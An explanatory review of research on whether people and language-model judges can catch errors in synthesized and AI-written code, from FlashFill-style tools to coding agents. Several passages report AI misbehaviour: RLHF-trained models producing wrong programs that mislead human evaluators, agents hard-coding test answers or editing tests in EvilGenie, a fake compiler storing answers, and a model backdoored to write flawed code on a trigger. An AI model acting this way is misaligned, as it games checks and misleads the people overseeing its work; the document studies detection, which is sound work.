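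Bursuc and colleagues consider repairing specifications an essential part of the work, and distinguishing inputs could help with that too. For the input 2, 1, 2, the faulty specification allows four results: an empty list, 1 alone, 2 alone, or 1 followed by 2. If a tool let a user choose the correct result from these four, she would pick the last and see from the other three that the specification was too weak.

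## Does reading a short program help people see that it is wrong?

A synthesizer can also show the user the finished program and let her judge it. Crichton (2019), in *Human-Centric Program Synthesis*, argues that programmers need this because they re-read, adjust and maintain their programs and pass them on to colleagues. He accepts that hiding the program works for users who couldn't understand it anyway, but says it "can not be a black box" for a programmer.

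Reading has one clear advantage over testing. A test covers a single input, while the text of a program covers every input at once. But reading will expose an error only if four things are true:

- The text determines what the program does on every input.
- A person can work out that behaviour from the text.
- She knows what the program should do.
- She looks.

Some errors in the initials programs are much easier to see than others. P4's Python code is just `"AL"`, and anyone who knows a little Python will see that it ignores the name. The reader doesn't need a new input or a second correct answer, so reading can catch a stored answer faster than testing can. However, a short program can still be hard to understand. The expression `"AGLH"[s>"B"::2]` also stores its answers, in only 16 characters, but most readers would have to puzzle over it.

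Omissions are harder to see. P3's code is `s[0]+s[s.find(" ")+1]`, which joins the first character to the character after the first space. For "Cher", `find` returns −1 because there is no space, adding 1 gives position 0, and the program returns "CC". P2 also returns "CC", since "Cher" is both the first word and the last. Neither program has code for one-word names, so the reader has to think of that case herself, which amounts to inventing a test input. Similarly, the libtiff repair deleted an overflow check and left no trace of it in the patched code, so only someone who already knew that the program needed the check would notice it was missing.

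### Does the text settle what the program does?

If the computer runs exactly the code on the screen, that code determines the program's behaviour. But a tool designed for readability may show a description instead of the code, or change the program to make it easier to read.

FlashProg, which asks users about doubtful outputs, describes its programs in English, using templates that its developers wrote by hand. One program extracts a list of authors by taking everything between the first space and the first full stop after "CamelCase". Programmers normally use that term for words joined with internal capitals, like "FlashFill", but FlashProg also applies it to a plain surname like "Wang". A reader who assumed the usual meaning would wrongly expect the program to fail on such a name. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that some templates may not let the user explore the full program, so she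 can switch to the code, which is always complete.

Making code readable can also change what it does. *Wrex* (Drosos, Barik and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool of the same name that writes Python for data scientists from examples in a table. The tool first finds a program using FlashFill's usual ranking and runs it on every row. It then looks for a shorter program that gives the same results on those rows and shows that one to the user.

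Suppose a user wants to extract the day from dates like "21-07-2012". The original program takes the digits at the start, while a shorter one, `input[0:2]`, takes the first two characters. If every day in the table has two digits, both programs return the same result on every row, and Wrex chooses the shorter one. If next month's file contains "4-12-2018", the original program would return "4", but the shorter one would return "4-".

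The readable program can therefore be wrong where the less readable one would have been right. But its error is easier to spot, since a programmer who sees `input[0:2]` might notice that it assumes two-digit days. For another task, Wrex's code takes three lines where the classic FlashFill algorithm would need more than 30, and few people would read that many lines closely. The shorter program is worth choosing only if its readers do notice such assumptions.

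### Can a reader work out the behaviour?

A reader can usually follow a short program through one input easily, but to find an error, they have to consider all the inputs that matter and identify one that gives a wrong result.

Drosos and colleagues include a program for initials among their examples of readable code. It finds the first and last runs of capital letters in a name and puts a full stop after each, so "Doug Funnie" becomes "D.F." It also handles the awkward names from the first section, giving "V.G." for "Vincent van Gogh" and "U.G." for "Ursula K. Le Guin". But it would turn "Ronald McDonald" into "R.D.", because the last capital is in the middle of the surname. A reader could understand every line and still miss this error because they didn't think of such a name.

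Two experiments with rules for robots measured how well people can judge all the cases at once. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) used signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. Many researchers have recommended such languages, arguing that people can read and check the rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

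In their own experiment, 62 adults each judged 30 rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who stood still. Participants saw a map and a rule and decided whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could answer "yes", "no, because some plan that obeys the rule would lose", or "no, because no plan can obey the rule".

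A made-up rule shows why this is difficult. Suppose blue must reach the flag within 30 steps and keep away from the red players for the first 10. A reader can easily picture a winning plan that obeys this rule. But a plan that runs into a red player at step 15 also obeys it, because blue only has to avoid red players for the first 10 steps.

On average, participants judged 45% of the rules correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They tended to approve rules, so they were usually right when a rule was sound but usually wrong when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This bias would be especially harmful when checking synthesized programs, because the programs that most need to be rejected are the ones that work in the cases people think of first.

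Participants were also only slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. The 13 people who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored somewhat better. They were also very confident, with no detectable difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers.

Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. The English version of the made-up rule above is clear, but finding the losing plan still takes some thought.

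In the follow-up *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder about each rule. They simplified the game so that one blue player only had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. They also allowed only two answers.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed it | 62 | 55 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
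| Accuracy expected from guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Symbols in each rule | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |

Accuracy was higher in 2024 mostly because there were fewer answers to choose from. Participants scored 12 points above guessing in the first experiment and 15 points above it in the second.

One group in the follow-up only read the rules, while two others also had to draw paths on the map before answering. To approve a rule, they had to draw three winning paths that obeyed it, and to reject one, they had to draw a losing path that obeyed it. Software told one of the drawing groups whether each path obeyed the rule. Accuracy was 62% for people who only read, 66% for those who drew paths without feedback and 67% for those who drew them with feedback, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Drawing took about twice as long, at 36 and 40 minutes compared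 with 20 for reading alone.

One likely reason is that three winning paths, like three passing tests, can't show that no losing path exists. Among people who drew paths without feedback, those who wrongly approved a bad rule were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have drawn paths that obeyed it. So people could understand a rule well enough to follow it and still miss the problem. Some people who correctly rejected a bad rule had drawn a losing path that broke the rule, so their answer was right but the path didn't prove it.

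One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues recommend training people to look for cases that obey the rule but defeat its purpose, and suggest that software could find and show such cases automatically. In their experiment, unlike the earlier one, whether a rule was sound had no significant effect on accuracy, so the bias towards approval may depend on the task.

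These rules are harder to judge than ordinary code. Each rule permits many plans on a single map, and the reader has to search them for a bad one, whereas a program usually gives one output for each input. A reader can also run a program to settle a doubt, but most participants had no way to run a rule, and many had only just learned the notation. The scores of 45% and 65% are therefore not estimates of how well people would judge three-line Python functions.

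People did better on an easier task. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers with training in logic decided whether a single sequence of events obeyed a rule. These participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag players, though their training and having only two answers to choose from would have helped. Someone reading a program can also make the task easier by tracing it on one input, but she has to know which input to choose.

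### Regular expressions with and without generated examples

Regular expressions, which describe text patterns, are closer to everyday programming. In *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues (2020) describe REGAE, a synthesizer that proposes several regular expressions that fit the user's examples. They tested it with 12 computer science students, 11 of whom had used regular expressions before.

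The tasks came from real questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, such as matching phone numbers made up of digits with an optional plus sign in front. Each student did one task with a basic version of REGAE and another with the full version, with 15 minutes for each. In the basic version, students read the proposed expressions, marked parts of them as right or wrong, and made up their own counterexamples. The full version could also generate examples. Some were small variations on the student's own examples, and others were corner cases, such as an empty string or a plus sign with no digits. The screen showed which ones an expression would accept.

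| | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who found a correct expression | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average rounds of synthesis | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Average time, with a limit of 15 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Confidence in the result, out of 7 | 3.5 | 7 |

Seven students said that, with the basic version, they found it hard to decide which parts of an expression to keep or reject because they didn't know what the finished expression would look like. Some marked the wrong part, which misdirected the search. Six complained about how long it took to invent counterexamples, and five struggled to interpret the expressions in the time available. One student who was good at regular expressions and quick to read them said there were often corner cases "I simply don't see beforehand".

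Generated examples can help a reader tell similar programs apart. In the phone-number task, one candidate uses `optional` for the plus sign and another uses `star`. A reader may vaguely remember that both allow the plus sign to be missing. REGAE can generate a string with two plus signs, which only the `star` version accepts, so she can see the difference without remembering the definitions. Two students said that examples like this also made the expressions easier to mark up.

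The generated examples may not explain the whole difference in results, because the full version also let students annotate their own examples, for instance by marking a plus sign as a fixed character and the numbers after it as any digits. Every student used this feature, and it gave the synthesizer better information, so the candidates themselves probably improved. Both versions displayed the expressions, so the experiment compared reading with little help to reading with a lot of help. It shows that being able to read the candidates was not enough for most of these students.

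The paper accidentally illustrates the same problem. One task was to accept only strings with no double hyphen. Zhang and colleagues print the intended answer twice, first correctly in REGAE's own language and then in standard notation as `^((?!\s\s).)*$`. In that notation, `\s` stands for a space or other blank character, so the expression rejects double spaces and accepts double hyphens. This is probably just a slip in the write-up, but it apparently went unnoticed even though the expression is only 14 characters long and the description of what it should do is right above it.

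### Does the reader know what should happen?

The researchers in all these experiments told participants exactly what the program or rule had to do. But a FlashFill user may not have decided, for instance, whether "Le Guin" counts as one surname. Reading P2 could at least prompt her to think about it. One data scientist who tried Wrex wanted to read the code "in case there was an ambiguity I didn't pick up on".

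The best evidence that reading helps comes from a case where the reader had a full written description. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write formal specifications and programs for 3,037 exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each exercise had a condition that defined the valid inputs, a statement of what counted as a correct output, a version of that statement that a computer could run on test cases, and a program. Everything had passed a set of test cases, and language models acting as judges had approved it.

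One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, then read all four parts for 300 of the exercises and compared them with the original descriptions, without help from any model. This reviewer recorded an error only after producing a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file. The team confirmed errors in 22 of the 300 exercises (7.3%). The reviewer had found 21 of these, and the team found the last while trying to prove the program correct.

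A reader can therefore catch errors that tests and automated judges have missed. But the 21 out of 22 overstates how many errors a reader catches, because nobody can count the errors that both methods missed. A fairer check uses errors found in some other way. The team had also tried to prove, for each exercise, that the two versions of the specification agreed. Together, the reviewer and these proof attempts found 14 errors in the specifications.

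| Who or what found the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| The reviewer only | 9 |
| The reviewer and the proof attempts | 3 |
| The proof attempts only | 2 |

The proof attempts exposed five errors, and the reviewer caught three of them. Five errors are too few for a reliable percentage, but three out of five is less impressive than 21 out of 22. The nine errors that only the reviewer found are equally strong evidence in favor of review. In those cases, the team had already proved that the two versions agreed, but both contained the same misunderstanding of the exercise. No proof of agreement could have revealed that misunderstanding, but a person could find it by comparing the specification with the description.

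One of the two errors that the reviewer missed concerns whether the text settles the behaviour. The specification contained a clause of the form

∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B.

A person would naturally read this as "for every position i below n, A is true exactly when B is", but Lean groups the symbols as (i < n → A) ↔ B. For any position at or beyond n, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the clause requires B to be true there too. As a result, the specification rejected every possible output.

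Wang and colleagues also had two experts review 100 specifications that their trained models had written and that the automatic checks had accepted. The experts found ten with errors, and in each one the condition for valid inputs left out a limit stated in the exercise, such as the permitted range of a number or the format of a time. Random testing had missed these errors because random inputs rarely fall right at a missing limit. The experts agreed on all 20 specifications that they both read and found the same two errors.

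This shows that people can notice an omission, the kind of error P3 has, if they know what to look for. The experts had a list of stated limits and could check the specification for each one. A spreadsheet user has no such list, so she would have to remember that some people have one name or four. If she had remembered that, she could already have given one of those names as an example.

Unlike ordinary users, the reviewers were also experts whose task was to find errors, and they had a set question to answer about each part. A user who reads a synthesized program usually wants to get on with her work, and the program has just given the right answer for all her examples.

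### Do people look?

People who are shown a program may not read it, or may not understand it if they do. Mayer and colleagues give the example of ConvertFrom-String, a feature of Microsoft's PowerShell that learns from examples how to extract data from text. Expert users complained that they couldn't see what the feature was doing, so Microsoft added an option to display the top-ranked program. One of the experts replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

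FlashProg's English descriptions of programs were partly a response to such complaints, and Mayer and colleagues tested whether they helped. The 29 people who completed the study ranged from a man with no programming experience to people with more than 15 years of it. Each extracted data from three files: a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results for "chair" and a log from a biology experiment. They used a different interface for each file. The basic one let them highlight examples and check the output. The second added a view of the program in English, where they could swap parts of the program for alternatives. The third combined the basic interface with FlashProg's questions about doubtful outputs. The pairing of files and interfaces varied from person to person.

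The researchers chose 6 to 13 values in each file that were easy to get wrong, and counted how many each person extracted incorrectly. The table compares the program view and the questions. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| | Program view | Questions |
|---|---|---|
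| Fewer errors than with the basic interface | p = 0.06 | p = 0.01 |
| People who used the feature | 13 of 29 (45%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Average rating for usefulness, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Higher confidence in the result | No significant difference | p = 0.07 |

Mayer and colleagues count both reductions in errors as significant, but the evidence for the program view is clearly weaker. They found no significant difference when they compared the two features directly, so the study doesn't show that questions prevent more errors than the program view does. However, people were much more willing to answer a question than to read a program. FlashProg opened the program view automatically when it was available, but more than half of the participants didn't use it, and nine of the 13 who did use it didn't report trying the alternatives.

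It is not obvious why errors fell, since so few people used the program view. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may have spent longer looking at the screen when the view was there, and so caught more mistakes in the output. But they found no significant difference in how long people took, so this explanation has no direct support. Either way, the result is weak evidence that people found errors by understanding the program.

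The study also provides little evidence about new inputs, where reading should have its greatest advantage over checking the output. All the errors the researchers counted were in the file on the screen, and a careful person could have found them without reading any program. Neither feature made a significant difference to how far participants said they would trust the program on other files. More than 50 other people dropped out before the end, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

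Professional programmers seem more eager to read the code. Drosos and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists before building Wrex, and all seven wanted a tool that produced code they could inspect. They then tested Wrex on 12 other data scientists with tasks such as rounding coordinates and reformatting dates. Given five minutes per task, participants completed all 36 tasks they attempted with Wrex, but only 12 of 36 when they wrote the code by hand.

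That is strong evidence that synthesis saves time, but it doesn't show whether reading the code helps people find errors. Nobody used a version of Wrex that hid the code, and everyone had a short piece of checking code that confirmed when a task was done correctly, so nobody had to find an error by reading. The participants' comments are evidence about trust. Several said that readable code was the best way to gain their confidence, and one said that correct results on the examples were not enough if the code was too hard to follow.

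In the experiment with robot rules, the people with the most relevant training were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiar-looking code might make data scientists similarly overconfident, though Drosos and colleagues didn't test this. After their study, they improved the code's appearance, and its median acceptability rating rose from 3 to 5 out of 5. One change was to remove the code that handled runtime errors, because it made the main step harder to find. Removing it also left fewer reminders that unusual inputs exist.

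Some participants wanted Wrex to tell them what it had assumed about edge cases, or to ask them for examples of them. For P3, a note that none of the examples had more than one space would take a few seconds to read. Unlike the code, it would also give her a reason to think of a name like "Ursula K. Le Guin".

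## Can readers catch the error in long code written by language models?

The programs in those studies were short enough to read in full. A language model can write thousands of lines for one request, and a reviewer can't trace all of them for even a single input. At an assumed pace of 300 lines an hour, reading the 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote would take 620 hours, or more than 15 working weeks. So a reviewer reads some parts closely, skims others and assumes the rest is correct.

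Sampling works worst for faults that lie in how the parts interact. A reviewer who reads a random fifth of the files has a 20% chance of reading the one file that contains a simple fault. If she has to see two particular files to notice the fault, her chance is about 4%, and with three files it is 0.8%. Real reviewers do better because they follow suspicious code from one file to the next, but only after something makes them suspicious.

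Reviewers can also miss an error because it comes late in the code they are reading. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each, with one defect in the first file and a different one in the last. Half of the developers saw these two files in the opposite order. One defect gave a discount only to customers above membership level 2, when those at levels 2 to 4 should have received it. The odds of finding this defect were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the developers found it in the first file, for example, about 26% would find it in the last. The order made no difference to how often developers found the other defect, a missing command that let one case run on into the next.

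*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for similar effects in 330,343 pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Each additional file in a request lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. However, files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. The share of files that needed a fix rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth, so file order explains little of what reviewers miss.

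### Programs that pass a quick check

An early experiment on model-written code suggested that training could make errors harder for people to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people approve of. Their programming task used APPS, a set of difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each. Ten students with Python experience judged whether a small model's programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

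In training, Wen and colleagues replaced the students' verdicts with a simple check that rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this check because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

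| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than before training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled branches. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing, and some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test.

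The result resembles overfitting to the way reviewers test code. Training favored programs that passed simple tests, and the students then checked them with simple tests. Reading the code might have revealed errors that the tests missed, but the programs had also become harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. Most concerned a second task, answering questions about stories, in which the software cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. When the critics repaired one version of that task, training made the answers more accurate. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and lost their endings, according to the full version of the critique. The critics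 would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the programming result, and they did not repeat the study with people. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and they stand by their claim.

The students did accept more wrong programs after the model was trained, but the critique casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such programs. The percentages are mainly of historical interest because the study used ten students and a model that is very weak by today's standards.

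### What reviewers miss when the checks pass

A more recent study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), recorded where people's checks went wrong. In the experiment, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

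People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The table shows how far they got along the usual route.

| Step | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest loss came between the first two steps, because many people only reran the supplied example or told the agent to "check" its work. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

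In five cases, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realize what it meant. People were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. People averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of the time not typing. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest they may have been reading or thinking about unusual cases, so reading may have helped them choose what to test.

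Experience helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Finding out about earlier mistakes also helped, as the success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. But the alertness may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 in 11 result is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

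Each task involved a single function, so length can't explain these failures. Longer code would presumably be even harder to check. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that he or she would check more when the stakes were high.

Experts who know a project can catch functional errors that tests miss. In a METR study, four maintainers rejected some AI-written patches that had passed the tests because core functionality failed, the patch broke other code, or the style was poor. The changes were small, and the human-written versions averaged about 17 lines. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, all of which their projects had already merged, so even expert readers often disagree about the same few lines.

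### Giving the reader less to read

If long code is the problem, one proposal is to have people review assertions written by a model instead. An assertion is a one-line statement of what must be true of a function's result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a model-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

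Readers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. One function returns the sorted elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. An incorrect assertion compares its result with a list built by going through the first input and keeping any repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. The two examples supplied with the function don't expose the error, because the first list in each has no repeated numbers.

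Explanations in plain English made no overall difference to accuracy. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones did, and made people more confident than they were with no explanation. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased people's mental workload, regardless of the code's size or their experience. It attributes the increase to readers having to both understand the code and check what the assistant wrote about it.

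More structured help may work better. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) presents a tool that guides people through checking a model's code. The tool raised the share of correct programs, but only eight people took part in the main study.

Telling reviewers where the code came from is an easier measure, with mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers searched more, verified more and made better repairs when they knew that a model had written the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used only human-written code and labelled some of it as a model's work. The label made reviewers take longer, but they did not look more closely.

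In all these experiments, someone reads the code, but in practice people may not. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people about everyday use, and one described trying a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that the share of pull requests with review records ranged across coding agents from 5.4% for Codex to 51.2% for Copilot. Someone may have read the others without leaving a record, so these figures don't show how much code goes unread.

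### EvilGenie: reading against testing

Language models can read much more code than people can. EvilGenie, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, compares code review by language models with hidden tests. For each contest problem, the agent had ten minutes to work in a folder that contained the problem, most of the tests and the script that ran them, all of which it could open and edit. The researchers had removed a random 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

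They looked for cheating by running the hidden tests, checking whether the agent had changed the test files, and having language models read the finished program alongside the problem and judge it. A person then reviewed the 27 suspicious cases. Hard-coding was rare on the clear problems and common on the nine ambiguous ones.

The judges did well on the clear problems. GPT-5 missed no confirmed hacks and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks. Hidden tests added little. The three heuristic solutions that passed every test were found only because GPT-5 had read the code and marked it as heuristic.

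On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved a problem with a wrong test. The judges did not see the tests, so code written to produce the test's wrong answer could look like an honest mistake. A reader may need to know which cases are tested to recognise special-casing.

One program calculated the right answer, then compared it with stored values such as 33.4 and 929.0 so that it could print each with the number of decimals the tests expected. Its output was correct, so no test would reveal this, but anyone who reads the code can see the stored values. GPT-5 called such programs hacks. Gabor and colleagues counted this label as a false alarm but acknowledge that the case is borderline.

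This evidence in favour of reading is thin. People confirmed only 12 hacks among 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code, and the published rates imply that about four of those hacks came from clear problems. A judge that missed half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Nobody systematically read the programs that raised no suspicion, so a hack that every detector missed would count as an honest solution.

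Contest programs are also short and usually fit in one file. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large projects. Judges did do worse on them in ImpossibleBench, where they caught a much smaller share of the cheats on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

### Can a model stand in for the person?

The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can already find defects, enforce style and keep a team informed at lower cost than human reviewers, so it no longer makes sense to require a person to inspect every change. The human results above give the argument some force, because reviewers fixed 39% of hidden defects and an agent could match that without being very good.

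A model still has to know what the program is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions. When the bugs were textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude found all five in every run. In a second set, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function called for aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although passing either limit should have been enough, and nothing in the code shows that "and" should be "or". Across four models, the detection rate for bugs like these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was.

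Models also reject a lot of correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found this with five models on three sets of programs, and more elaborate instructions made the problem worse. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), every model underestimated the correctness of code written by people, and sometimes models rejected correct code because they misread a statement.

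False alarms matter because most patches that pass the tests are correct. Suppose 15 of every 100 are wrong, and a judge catches 80% of those but also rejects 20% of the correct ones. It would reject 12 wrong patches and 17 correct ones. The share of wrong patches among those it accepts would fall from 15% to about 4%, but someone would have to sort through the 29 rejected patches to find the 12 that are wrong. A person who judges no better than the participants in these experiments would undo some of that improvement.

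Better evidence may help a reviewing model more than greater size. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied 411 records of coding agents at work. When reviewing models received an organised summary of unchecked evidence, they caught more defects but also rejected more good patches. When they received the results of the official tests, five of the six models caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches, and two classified all 122 held-out cases correctly. Model size did not consistently predict accuracy. But the official tests largely contain the answer, and Guo and colleagues point out that such tests don't exist for new work.

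The agent that wrote the code is a poor substitute for those tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to a program in stages. When a stage failed the hidden tests, the agents later failed to notice the error 94.9% of the time. Stages where the agent's own final test passed also passed the hidden tests for the new feature 52.7% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. A separate reviewer might not share the agent's misunderstandings, but it would still need to get the requirements from someone who knows them.

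### Code compared with a neural network

A long program is still much easier to inspect than a neural network. A network trained to turn names into initials might memorise the training names without learning a rule. It would then behave like a lookup table, but it would consist of thousands or millions of numbers, with no entry that pairs "Ada Lovelace" with "AL". Codex's fake compiler, by contrast, kept its stored answers in a 2,900-line table. A reviewer could find that table by opening the right file, without understanding the rest of the program.

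Researchers have also tried to detect flawed code from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They use a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations and tries to predict something about the text. An earlier probe scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, when tested on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on wrong programs from a model they had trained themselves, and it did little better than guessing. They tested only one method on one small model, and the probe may have failed because that model's activations contained no sign that its programs were wrong.

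Readable code therefore offers a useful but limited way to check machine-learned behaviour. People and software can search the code for stored answers, run one part separately, or compare two versions line by line, even long after the program was written. But the experiments show that people often don't make the check that matters, even when they have only a single function to read. Reading a program also doesn't reveal how the neural network that wrote it will behave next time. If the model writes one function that actually computes initials, the next may still contain a table of names.
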